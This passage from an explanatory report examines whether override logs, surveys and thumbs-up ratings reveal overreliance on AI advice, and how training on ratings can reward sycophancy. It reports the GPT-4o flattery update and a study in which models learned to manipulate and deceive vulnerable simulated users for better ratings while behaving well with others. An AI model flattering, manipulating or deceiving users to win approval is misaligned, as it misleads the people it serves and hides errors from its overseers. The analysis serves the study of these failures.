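One remedy is to require a reason for every decision. Agreeing would then no longer be quicker than overriding, and users would be accountable for following bad advice as well as for rejecting good advice. However, this would add work. With the better AI in the example, users override 150 recommendations and accept 850. If each reason takes ten seconds to type, requiring reasons for acceptances would add almost two and a half hours per 1,000 recommendations, mostly spent on advice that was right.

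The wording of the question also matters. A doctor can answer "Why do you agree?" with "because the AI is usually right", without looking at the patient. Asking which symptom or test result best supports the decision requires the doctor to give at least one fact about the case. The software can ask that question in the same words whether the doctor has accepted or rejected the advice.

Asking about a random sample would reduce the work. If the software asked for a reason on one in 20 acceptances, users in the example would write about 43 extra reasons instead of 850. They wouldn't know which decisions they would have to explain, so they might stay careful on the others too. The sample would also give the developer some information about accepted recommendations, which an override log leaves out. But agreeing would still be easier than overriding unless the software chose the cases before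 users made their decisions and asked about those cases whatever they decided.

Another possibility is to require a reason for dangerous actions instead of for disagreement with the AI. In the antibiotic trial, clinicians had to justify prescribing an unnecessary drug. A hospital could require the same justification even when an AI recommends the drug and the doctor agrees. Doctors would then explain the decisions where mistakes do most harm, and they wouldn't have to justify a decision just because it differed from the AI's advice. This would add little work if dangerous actions are rare. It would also avoid the delay that cognitive forcing designs add to every decision, though doctors would still see the AI's advice before forming their own view.

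### US and EU rules

US rules require certified health record software to let hospitals export users' feedback on rule-based alerts, but they don't require doctors to give reasons for overriding those alerts. *Decision support interventions* (2024), ONC's guide for software developers, also describes a requirement that the software let a limited group of users configure alerts based on a user's role. A hospital could use this function to change who sees an alert if its override data show that the alert is useful to pharmacists but not to specialists.

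The feedback requirement appears to have survived the deregulation of October 2026. ONC's final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), usually called HTI-5, removes 14 of the certification programme's 60 criteria and revises another seven (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*). Decision support is among the revised criteria. In the proposed rule, published in the Federal Register (2025), ONC planned to delete the paragraph just before the feedback requirement and renumber the requirement from (ii)(C) to (ii)(B), without changing what it demanded.

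Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports that the cuts to decision support remove two other requirements: the descriptions of how predictive tools were built and tested, and the duty to manage those tools' risks. Nonalgorithmic reports the same two removals, effective December 28, 2026. The proposal and the reported changes therefore strongly suggest that the feedback requirement survives, but a hospital that depends on the export function should confirm this in the final regulatory text.

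Software companies must still support feedback on rule-based alerts. That requirement never covered predictive models, and the risk management duty for those models is about to end. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to demand information about a model's training data, testing and monitoring in their purchase contracts, and again with every update. The same contracts could require exportable records of overrides and acceptances.

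The European Union's AI Act addresses overreliance more explicitly. Suppliers must design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of automation bias and can disregard, override or reverse the output. Suppliers must also monitor how their systems perform after sale. Organisations that use the systems must assign competent people to oversee them, monitor how they work, and keep any automatically generated logs they control for at least six months. These duties make it easier to override an AI and to investigate the override later, but they don't require users to give a reason.

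When the Act became law in 2024, its duties for high-risk AI were set to apply from August 2026 for most high-risk uses, such as recruitment, and from August 2027 for AI in products that already need outside safety approval, including many medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. On either timetable, the duties do not yet apply to AI in those medical devices.

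## Do surveys after a decision reveal overreliance?

Override justifications leave out everyone who accepted the AI's advice. A survey can include those users, because a tool can show everyone the same question, whatever they decided. But the answers reveal overreliance only if people who accept wrong output answer differently from people who accept correct output.

### What the questions ask

| Form | Sample question | When |
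|---|---|---|
| Single trust rating | From 0 to 10, how much do you trust the AI to help with this kind of task? | After each case |
| Trust scale | How strongly do you agree that the system is reliable? That it is competent? (and so on) | After a session |
| Confidence rating | How sure are you that your answer is right? | Before the advice, after it, or both |
| Prompt inside a product | Did this suggestion help you? | Now and then, during work |

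The longer scales cover several aspects of trust. The Trust in Automation questionnaire, for example, has questions about the system's reliability and predictability, the user's familiarity with it and the developers' intentions. A single question can't cover all of these, but people will answer it many times in an afternoon.

A confidence rating measures how sure users are of their own answer. A doctor may feel sure of a dengue diagnosis because of the patient's symptoms or because the AI agreed, and the rating doesn't show which.

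The timing of a survey affects what its answers mean. A doctor who rates an AI tool before the blood test comes back is saying how well they expect it to do. After the result, the rating partly reflects how the tool did for that one patient. Answers to a questionnaire at the end of the month depend on which patients the doctor remembers.

Few people answer surveys, and those who do may not be typical. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, surveyed 349 technical workers about their AI tools. Only about 2% of the people it emailed took part, although it paid most participants. Suppose 300 of a tool's 1,000 users distrust it, and 4% of them answer a survey, compared with 1% of the other 700. The developer would get 12 replies from users who distrust the tool and seven from users who don't, so 63% of respondents would distrust it, compared with 30% of all users. Inviting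 more people would bring in more replies but leave the same bias.

The wording of a question also affects the answers. "How much time did the AI save you?" assumes that it saved some. Even careful questions can produce very different answers. METR asked the same workers in three ways how much more valuable AI had made their work, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. When it asked how much faster they worked, the median was three times. METR had expected a higher figure for speed, because people use AI for low-value jobs that would once have taken days. But two of the value questions also produced different answers, even though METR had designed them to match.

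### Errors that nobody noticed

Suppose an AI tool diagnoses dengue in two patients who have something else. One doctor sees that the symptoms don't fit, rejects the diagnosis and gives the tool three out of ten. The other accepts the diagnosis and gives the tool nine. The doctor who overrelied on the tool gives it the higher score, and better survey wording can't solve this because that doctor doesn't know about the error.

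In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants classified samples with the help of an AI that gave biased advice. Afterwards, 93% of those who had read a warning about errors said they had noticed some, compared with 81.6% of those who had not. Participants who accepted the biased advice more often, and so made more mistakes, also tended to rate the AI's suggestions as more helpful (a correlation of 0.43).

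A very high rating could therefore be a warning sign of overreliance, but it could just as well come from someone who accepts good advice and is rightly pleased with it.

### Trust scores and agreement

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Trust is the Same*, measured how closely reported trust correlates with behaviour. They asked 298 people to imagine working in a university's student support office and to judge whether each of 15 students would graduate or drop out. A simulated AI made a prediction for each student and was wrong about four. Participants learned how they had done only at the end, after filling in a trust questionnaire.

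Trust scores and agreement with the AI had a correlation of only 0.25, so differences in trust accounted for about 6% of the variation in agreement. People who said they knew little about the subject reported less trust in the AI but relied on it just as much as others.

Spillner and colleagues conclude that reported trust and reliance are distinct and that researchers should measure both. This is sensible, but the low correlation may exaggerate the gap, because 15 decisions give only a rough measure of how much someone relies on an AI. If every participant had had the same 73% chance of agreeing on every case, luck alone would have given their agreement rates a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, close to the actual 12.5. Luck probably explains less than this suggests, because some cases were harder than others, but so much noise would weaken any correlation. The comparison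 also used overall agreement, not acceptance of the four wrong predictions.

The experiment gives a clearer reason to doubt surveys. Half the participants saw the AI's prediction immediately, and the other half had to decide first. Deciding first raised the odds of accepting a wrong prediction by nearly 60%. Buçinca and colleagues found the opposite for their forcing designs, so this result weakens the case for making users answer first. Yet reported trust did not differ overall between the two procedures. Among people who also saw explanations, trust was higher when they had decided first (3.34 out of 5, compared with 3.09). Choosing a design by trust score, like choosing one by user satisfaction, could therefore favour the one with more overreliance.

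### When the advice gets worse

A survey might still help detect when a tool starts to fail, if ratings fall too. Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, tested this at Paderborn University with 131 people, who sorted either abstract shapes into two types or pictures into real and AI-generated. Participants first did the task alone, then in a second session saw 216 images with advice that supposedly came from an AI. The advice was right about 90% of the time for the first three blocks of 24 images. Its accuracy then fell to 75%, 60% and 45% over the next three blocks, before returning to 90%. Five times during the session, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted the advice, how much they distrusted it and how much they used it.

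The second rating came just after the block with 75% accuracy, when the expected number of errors had risen from about two in 24 to six in 24. Neither trust nor distrust had changed reliably by then. By the third rating, after the two worst blocks, trust had fallen and distrust had risen.

The paper's abstract states instead that trust rose and distrust fell, and the signs in the paper's regression table fit the abstract if read in the usual way. But the results section and conclusion describe a fall in trust, as do Paderborn University's press release *AI study shows* and Peters's (2025) dissertation *Healthy Distrust in the Context of Artificial Intelligence*, which includes the study. So the abstract is probably wrong.

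When the advice improved again, participants' performance returned to its earlier level, but their trust did not. A developer who read only the final trust ratings would have thought the tool was still doing badly. Participants' answers to the question about use did recover, which suggests that asking people what they did may track their behaviour better than asking how they feel.

People who reported more trust gained more from correct advice and lost more from wrong advice, with both correlations nearly 0.4. The ratings therefore partly indicated how heavily people relied on the AI, but not whether they relied on it in the right cases.

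Peters and Scharlau also told about half the participants to stay cautious and decide for themselves when to use the advice. The others read that the AI generally performed well and that they should use it. The sceptical instruction slightly reduced the benefit of correct advice and didn't reliably protect people from wrong advice. Participants who read it accepted 44% of the wrong advice, compared with 46% in the other group, and their overall performance was about the same or slightly worse. They saw the instruction only once, before the task, so warnings that appear throughout could still help.

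### Developers who felt faster

Surveys also ask people how a tool has affected their work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial that compared such answers with measured times. Sixteen software developers listed 246 real tasks on projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, they forecast how long it would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI tools for it.

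The developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had recorded these times themselves, so poor memory for individual tasks can't fully explain the error. A more likely explanation is that nobody does the same task both with and without AI, so a developer who finishes in 70 minutes with AI never finds out that it would have taken 60 without.

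Slower work doesn't show that the developers accepted wrong output, and their code still had to pass strict reviews. But they could ignore the AI whenever they thought it wouldn't help, so they seem to have misjudged when to use it. If the study had relied only on an exit survey, it would have counted the AI as a success.

METR (2025) considered "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" a sturdier lesson than "AI slows down developers". Its later results support that caution:

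| | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| From August 2025, ten of the same developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| From August 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

In its February update, METR (2026) calls the newer data unreliable. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% said they had held back tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. METR believes AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026 and that the new figures understate the effect, because the missing tasks are the ones where AI helps most.

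A developer who believed throughout both trials that AI saved 20% of their time would have been off by 39 percentage points in the first but close to the central estimate for returning developers in the second. Their survey answer would have been the same in both, so only the measured times could show when it was accurate.

### The best case for asking

The strongest evidence for surveys comes from *Adjust for Trust*, in which Srinivasan and Thomason used each trust rating to decide how the AI would behave on the next problem. On each of 30 problems, participants gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and gave a final answer. They then learned the correct answer and rated from 0 to 10 how much they trusted the AI to help with the task. In some experiments, graduates answered science questions with two options, and in others, doctors chose between four diagnoses for invented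 patients.

Doctors' trust ratings predicted whether they would accept the AI's diagnosis on the next problem. When they disagreed with the AI, they switched to 26% of its wrong diagnoses if their trust was high, compared with 8% if it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its right diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. A high rating therefore signalled a greater risk of overreliance, though doctors with high trust still resisted about three-quarters of the AI's mistakes.

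Across the tasks, trust and switching had correlations of 0.80 to 0.95, which aren't comparable with the 0.25 in the student support experiment. Srinivasan and Thomason grouped decisions by trust level and correlated the averages, which removes most of the noise in individual choices. Unlike Spillner and colleagues' participants, theirs had also just seen whether the AI was right.

When a user's trust was 4 or lower, the adaptive version added an explanation supporting the AI's answer. When trust was above 8, it instead gave reasons the answer might be wrong. The supporting explanations cut inappropriate reliance by 9% to 38% across the three combinations of task and AI, and the headline result is the 38% cut. Inappropriate reliance here means the sum of the overreliance and underreliance rates, counted only at low-trust moments when the user and the AI disagreed. At high-trust moments, the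 reasons for doubt cut the same sum by 19% to 36%.

Srinivasan and Thomason tested pauses only on the science questions. Making users with high trust wait ten seconds before giving their final answer reduced overreliance. Showing users with low trust a ten-second message that the AI was thinking didn't help.

Explanations shown every time helped less than explanations that depended on the rating, and sometimes did harm. This suggests that the rating was useful, but no group saw explanations at random moments but just as infrequently, so some of the benefit may have come from showing them less often. The groups were also small, with 20 doctors or 30 graduates in each. Comparisons of low-trust moments across groups aren't fully randomised either, because the explanations could change who reported low trust later.

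The results carried over to a real language model, Llama 3.1, on the science questions. Overreliance at high trust fell from 56% to 42%, and underreliance at low trust fell from 65% to 44%.

Srinivasan and Thomason tried five methods of inferring trust from records of past cases instead of asking users, using information such as how often the AI had recently been right. The best method had a correlation of about 0.5 with users' ratings, and none was good at identifying moments of very high or very low trust. Asking users directly therefore provided information that these records did not.

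### Repeated surveys in real work

Laboratory participants have little at stake, and most learn the right answer quickly or not at all. *Missing Pieces* (Chen, Sadeh and colleagues, 2024) followed 51 gig drivers, who carry passengers or deliver food for companies such as Uber and DoorDash. An AI tool suggested when the drivers should work and estimated their earnings. The researchers repeatedly measured their trust in the tool as they used it.

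Drivers who thought the estimates had been accurate reported more trust and more willingness to rely on the tool. Showing a range of possible earnings raised trust, although the researchers had expected the visible uncertainty to lower it. More detailed estimates and more cautious wording made drivers more willing to rely on the tool even when their trust was low.

Repeating the questions showed how attitudes changed with experience, which a single survey at the end would have missed. But the ratings followed how accurate the tool seemed to drivers. A driver can compare a week's pay with the estimate, but not with what different hours would have paid. Drivers could therefore come to trust the tool for its accurate estimates even if it recommended a poor schedule.

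### Filing the answer, acting on it or showing it back

Surveys do little to help the people who fill them in if the answers are only stored. Srinivasan and Thomason compared people who rated their trust after each problem with people who did not, and kept the AI's behaviour the same for both groups. Final accuracy was 61.9% for those who gave ratings and 60.2% for those who did not, and overreliance was 34.8% and 37.2%. The gains in their other experiments came from changing the AI's behaviour in response to the ratings.

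When a tool acts on ratings, a user who learns that a nine triggers a ten-second wait can answer eight to avoid it. A company could also use only the half of the method that suits it, persuading doubtful users and leaving trusting ones alone. This would increase acceptance and might also increase overreliance.

Another option is to show users their answers beside the results. Answers to a question about a specific case, such as "How likely is this diagnosis to be correct?", are much easier to check than a general trust rating, which no single case can prove right or wrong. Suppose a doctor gives a high likelihood for 12 of the AI's diagnoses and a low one for eight, and tests later confirm eight of the 12 (67%) and six of the eight (75%). The doctor was more confident in the group that was correct less often. Twenty cases are too few to prove much, but the doctor would have a reason to check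 the next confident judgement.

Ma and colleagues' feedback session, which did something similar with people's confidence in their own answers, left overreliance unchanged.

In METR's survey, its own staff, who knew how far developers had misjudged their speed in the first trial, reported smaller gains from AI than any other group. METR leans weakly towards the view that this knowledge made their estimates more realistic. They may instead have overcorrected, or AI may help less with their kind of work.

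## Do user ratings show developers overreliance or reward it?

A thumbs-up is a one-question survey, and like longer surveys it can mislead developers about the tool, because people who believe a wrong answer may rate it highly. Developers can also train AI models on these ratings, and training on misleading ones can make the tool itself worse.

### From a click to a new model

Suppose a traveller comes home with a fever caused by dengue, assumes it is flu and asks a chatbot. The chatbot agrees that flu is the likely cause, and the relieved traveller presses thumbs-up.

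Like survey answers, ratings come only from people who choose to give them. Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, notes that people are more likely to rate conversations that stand out as very helpful or very bad. An error that nobody notices doesn't stand out as bad. In this invented example, 1,000 users get the same wrong answer. One in five of those who notice the error presses thumbs-down, and one in 20 of the others presses thumbs-up:

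| | Half of users notice | One in ten notices |
|---|---|---|
| Users who notice the error | 500 | 100 |
| Thumbs-down | 100 | 20 |
| Thumbs-up | 25 | 45 |
| Approval rate | 20% | 69% |

The answer is equally wrong in both columns, but its approval rate is more than three times as high in the one where more users overrely on it.

The developer also has to guess what the user liked. Pressing thumbs-up or thumbs-down under one of Claude's answers anonymously sends Anthropic the full text of the conversation, but the traveller may have been rating the diagnosis, the kind tone or the speed of the reply. The developer can filter out spam and repeated clicks, but those filters won't remove the traveller's thumbs-up, because it is sincere.

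Ratings belong to old answers, while training requires scores for new ones. Developers often solve this with a preference model, a second AI that learns from people's past judgements to predict which answers they will like. When people have compared pairs of answers, a standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, links the scores to their choices:

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

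If the two scores are equal, the probability is 50%. If A scores one point higher, it is 73%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the choices people made. Correctness affects the scores only as far as raters recognise it. Suppose raters compare a correct answer with a wrong one that agrees with what they already think. Those who know the facts always choose the correct answer, and the rest choose the wrong one 60% of the time. If 10% of raters know the facts, only 46% of all raters choose the correct answer, so training gives the wrong one a higher score. The correct answer scores higher only if more than one rater in six knows the facts.

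OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the next step, reinforcement learning. The company gives its model a prompt, has it write responses, scores them, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The scores combine reward signals for whether the responses are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow OpenAI's written rules for its models, and whether users like them.

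OpenAI also uses ratings to decide what to release. Before a launch, it runs an A/B test in which a small number of users try the new version, and it looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between answers shown side by side, and their patterns of use. The traveller's click can therefore influence both a model's training and the decision to launch it.

### The GPT-4o update

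On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, April 27, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

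The update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI believed that this change and several others, including changes to how the model used memory and recent data, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and reported no experiment that removed only the thumbs signal. The episode is therefore good evidence that ratings can contribute to sycophancy, but it doesn't show how much they contributed.

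An example with invented numbers shows how one signal can weaken another. Suppose an honest answer scores 9 on the main signal and 5 on predicted thumbs, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9:

| Weight on main signal / thumbs | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 80% / 20% | 8.2 | 6.6 |
| 50% / 50% | 7.0 | 7.5 |

Neither answer has changed, but training now favours flattery. The switch happens when the weight on thumbs passes 3/7, or about 43%.

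OpenAI's pre-launch tests didn't stop the release. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of those it used for launch decisions measured sycophancy. Users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because of users' positive signals, a decision it later called wrong. Part of the problem was that OpenAI had trained the model to produce answers that users liked, then tested it partly by measuring whether users liked them, so the model could have passed that check without giving better answers.

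OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

### What ratings catch

User feedback also helped end the episode. OpenAI monitored it, among other signals, in the two days after the release, before deciding that the model's behaviour was unacceptable.

Ratings are especially useful for finding rare faults. Suppose a fault affects one conversation in 10,000. A test set of 1,000 conversations has less than a 10% chance of including it. Ten million real conversations would include it about 1,000 times, and if only 2% of the affected users complained, the developer would get about 20 reports.

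Users also do things that developers haven't planned for. OpenAI wrote that one of its biggest lessons was how many people had started asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had not been a main focus of its safety work. Developers can find unplanned uses like this in the conversations people rate, and then write tests for them.

OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A thumbs-up is weaker evidence that something went right, because the user may have missed an error. People also sometimes reject correct answers they don't like, much as participants in the used-car experiment overrode more good advice than bad. An engineer who reads the conversation can discard a mistaken complaint, but wrong answers that users liked are harder to find because nobody has reported them.

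### Experiments on flattery

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran a large test of how flattery affects ratings, published in *Science* as *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first gave 11 AI models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Forum users had judged every writer to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average.

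Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being one of these writers and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives in an eight-round live chat with an AI that either took their side or didn't.

| | Effect of the AI taking the user's side |
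|---|---|
| Rated quality of the response | 9% to 15% higher |
| Trust in the AI's ability | 6% to 8% higher |
| Trust in the AI's integrity | 6% to 9% higher |
| Willingness to use it again | 13% higher |
| Belief in having been right | 25% to 62% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 10% to 28% lower |

Participants also wrote messages to the other person in the conflict. After a disapproving reply, 75% of them apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% after an approving one. The approving replies also got better ratings, so a developer who trained a model on those ratings would get more approving replies.

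These experiments measure overreliance less directly than experiments with known right answers. The standard for the imagined conflicts was the forum's opinion, while the real conflicts had no standard, and some participants may well have been in the right. Cheng and colleagues also compared approval only with disapproval, without a neutral condition, because they found that people often took neutral replies as approval.

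*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of one model, GPT-5.4-mini. One was an ordinary assistant with no extra instructions. The others were told to put accuracy before agreement, to be mildly sycophantic, or to be strongly sycophantic. Naveed and Fain measured how often each version was still right after a simulated user had repeatedly pushed for a different answer. Separately, 200 people discussed three policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the versions.

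| Version | Right after pressure |
|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 81.9% |
| No extra instructions | 59.6% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% |

Participants found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the others. Its satisfaction rating averaged 3.76 on a five-point scale, compared with 4.41 for the ordinary version, which had no extra instructions. Participants also trusted it less than the ordinary version (3.73 against 4.26). The two sycophantic versions were rated no higher than the ordinary one, which already agreed with users a great deal. If this holds more widely, ratings would discourage developers from making an agreeable assistant more independent, but wouldn't push them to make it more flattering.

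Participants may have disliked the accuracy-first version's tone, which the instructions changed along with how readily it agreed. Tone is a less likely explanation for Cheng and colleagues' findings, because one of their experiments varied warmth separately and found no reliable effect on how people rated the quality of a reply. Naveed and Fain also measured accuracy and approval on different tasks, so no participant in their study knowingly preferred a wrong answer to a right one.

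In a second study by Naveed and Fain, 198 people each wrote two emails and revised them with feedback from one of the four versions. The final drafts showed no reliable difference in quality when graded by an AI, so the choice of version seems to matter little for a simple email.

The gap between approval and correctness was clearer when people had to judge whether a human or an AI had written a text. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used about 19,000 comparisons to train a model to write explanations that people liked. In 550 trials, people preferred the new explanations to those of an untrained model 62.2% of the time. But for texts written by AI, the new explanations often pointed to a human author. The paper traces this to the comparisons. When an AI had written the text and the two explanations disagreed about the author, people chose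 the correct one only 50.8% of the time. They had a stronger preference for longer explanations, so the preference model could learn more about length than about correctness.

*It Matters How You Say It* (2026) found a smaller mismatch when it compared several styles of AI advice for people evaluating information. The style participants liked best, which they called concise and easy to use, did not significantly improve accuracy. The style that improved accuracy most ranked third in their preferences.

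Large collections of ratings show a weaker preference for flattery. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that across three datasets of human comparisons, the preferred answers were slightly more validating on average than the rejected ones, and the difference was often largest where agreement was appropriate. In one dataset, Community Alignment, people often preferred the less validating answer. Whether ratings reward flattery therefore depends on who is rating, what they are asking about and what instructions they have. But a small average effect can hide a large one in a few kinds of conversation, such as the personal conflicts that Cheng and colleagues studied.

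### How people rated conversations that may have misled them

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for potentially disempowering conversations in a sample of 1.5 million real conversations with Claude. These are conversations that could lead the user to believe something false, adopt value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their own values. The first kind includes conversations in which the AI confirms a user's theory that they are under surveillance, and its severe form occurred in about one in 1,300 conversations.

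Sharma and colleagues classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Those with a moderate or severe potential to disempower users had a higher rate of thumbs-up ratings than average. This was true for all three kinds of disempowerment and across all topics.

The researchers also looked for signs that the potential harm had happened. When users seemed to have acted against their values, for example by sending a message that Claude had drafted and then regretting it, the share of thumbs-up ratings was below average. When users seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it, the share was above average. This makes sense because people who regret a message know something went wrong, while people who hold a false belief think the conversation helped them see the truth.

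The study doesn't prove that users prefer to be misled, because Sharma and colleagues couldn't see how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. Users who ask for reassurance may also tend to give a thumbs-up whatever answer they get. The signs of harm often included expressions of regret, so the low ratings in those conversations partly result from how harm was identified. The more important result is that the false beliefs could not be detected from the ratings.

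Someone who overrelies on an AI may not know it made an error, but they also have other reasons to rate it highly. The answer saved them the effort of checking, and if the AI agreed with them, they enjoyed being told they were right. They can also mistake its agreement for evidence. In an experiment with 557 people, *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) found that sycophantic feedback made participants less likely to discover the right answer and more confident in their own. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' research often described the AI that took their side as "objective" or "fair". A user who thinks they got an independent second opinion will naturally be more satisfied than one who knows the AI repeated their own view.

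### Training on approval

Researchers had warned about training on users' ratings before the GPT-4o update. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive these users to get better ratings. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. A developer who checked a few hundred ordinary conversations might therefore have missed the manipulation.

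That experiment used simulated users and trained on their feedback much more directly than companies generally do. The GPT-4o update, about six months later, was a milder case with real users, in which thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were one signal among several.

Sharma and colleagues tested a more typical training signal, a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers, such as a user asking an AI to settle a personal moral question. For each prompt, they generated up to 32 answers and used the preference model to pick the best. As the number of answers increased, which imitates stronger training, the share of disempowering answers among those picked neither rose much nor fell.

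### Clicks, edits and approvals

Implicit feedback doesn't require asking users for their opinion, but it has a similar weakness. When an AI suggests a few lines in a code editor, the programmer may accept them with one key, type something else, or accept them and then edit or undo them. The tool's developer can record these actions, measure the product by the share of suggestions accepted, and use pairs of accepted and rejected suggestions as training data, like the two answers in a comparison.

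When a programmer accepts a suggestion, they know only that the code looks right. A later edit is better evidence because the programmer has had time to read or run the code, but they may be fixing a bug, changing the style or adding the next feature. An undo within a few seconds is a clearer sign of rejection. If a bug appears three weeks later, someone may fix it in another file, and the tool won't connect the fix to the suggestion unless it also tracks the project's history. Code that stays unchanged for a month may be correct or may contain a mistake that nobody has found.

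AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, produce another kind of record. An agent may ask permission before it deletes a file, sends an email or runs a command, and the user can approve, refuse or interrupt. An approval rate near 100% fits two very different situations, as these invented figures show:

| Per 100 requests | Good agent, careful user | Poor agent, careless user |
|---|---|---|
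| Harmful requests | 1 | 10 |
| Harmful requests refused | 1 | 1 |
| Harmless requests refused | 0 | 0 |
| Approval rate | 99% | 99% |
| Harmful requests approved | 0 | 9 |

Interruptions are just as hard to interpret. A user may stop an agent often because it performs badly, or because the user is supervising a good agent closely. Training agents to avoid interruptions may reduce their mistakes, or it may make those mistakes harder to notice.

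The developer can separate the two columns only by finding out which requests were harmful. An expert can review a sample of approved requests, or the developer can insert a few test requests that a careful user should refuse, in a setting where approving them does no damage. If a user approves nine out of ten of these tests, a 99% approval rate is very little evidence about the agent. Users should know that such tests occur. Too many would waste their time and might teach them to look for planted errors instead of real ones.

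Usage patterns, which OpenAI includes in its A/B tests, can also reward flattery. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people were more willing to return to the AI that took their side. A developer who ignored thumbs-up ratings and counted only returning users could still end up favouring flattering answers.

### Safer uses of ratings

One remedy is to ask for ratings later, once users have seen what happened, but this helps only if they discover the mistake. The traveller who learned a week later that the fever was dengue would probably withdraw the thumbs-up. Claude users who regretted a message gave low ratings, which suggests that experience can change people's judgement, but those who had acted on false beliefs still rated their conversations well.

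Caprini, Goldberg and Jimenez Duran (2026), in *The supply and demand of AI sycophancy*, have registered a trial that tests this directly. They planned for 800 people to answer multiple-choice questions and rate 30 AI answers from zero to five stars. Half would learn the correct answer before rating and half afterwards. The trial also randomises whether the AI is right and whether it agrees with the participant, so it can separate a preference for agreement from an inability to spot errors. If people stop favouring wrong answers that agree with them once they know the truth, collecting ratings after people learn the correct answer would be a good remedy. If they still favour those answers, developers will need another source of information about correctness. The registration, from May 2026, contains no results.

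A second remedy is for experts to check a sample of conversations, whether or not users rated them. In the GPT-4o case, the expert testers were closer to the truth than the A/B test. A random sample of 400 conversations is enough to estimate how often a common problem occurs. If 9% of conversations are sycophantic, the estimate will usually be within three percentage points. Rare problems need a much larger sample, because if a severe problem occurs once in 1,300 conversations, there is about a three-in-four chance that a sample of 400 will miss it.

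An automatic classifier can search many more conversations and flag suspicious ones for experts to review. Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, quotes an Anthropic audit that used a classifier on conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance. The classifier checked whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged and gave praise only where it was due. It found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Developers can use this breakdown to decide where to look, without depending on users to notice the problem. Classifiers make mistakes too, so experts also need to check some of the conversations that aren't flagged.

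Developers could also ask separately whether an answer was correct and whether it was pleasant. This would help when users can tell the difference, as when a programmer finds that a politely worded answer contains code that doesn't run. It would help much less with errors users haven't noticed. In Cheng and colleagues' study, flattery raised participants' ratings of the AI's ability as well as its integrity, so the traveller would probably have pressed "correct" as readily as "pleasant". A third option, "I can't tell", would at least keep some guesses out of the data.

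Developers can also ask users what they would want if their belief turned out to be false. *Position* (2026), a paper on what goals developers should give AI, calls this a real improvement on ordinary ratings, because people who say they want accuracy often reward whatever feels right at the time. But the paper considers it only a partial solution, since users' existing beliefs can still influence the answer and the question still measures accuracy through preference.

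The most direct remedy is to limit how much ratings count in training. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This may reduce the reward for momentary flattery, but it still measures satisfaction. Giving ratings a low weight doesn't always protect users either. In the earlier example, the main signal scored the honest answer 9 and the flattering one 6, so a small weight on thumbs ratings did no harm. If the main signal scores both answers 8, even a 1% weight on thumbs ratings is enough to favour the flattering one. Ratings therefore have the most influence where the developer has no good test of correctness, such as in advice about a quarrel.

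For this reason, using thumbs-down to find conversations that engineers should read is safer than using thumbs-up as a training target. Developers can still train on approval if they first check the answers another way and let users' preferences decide only between those that pass. They also need a launch test that users' approval can't override. OpenAI promised one in May 2025, saying it would treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a release even if the A/B tests looked good.

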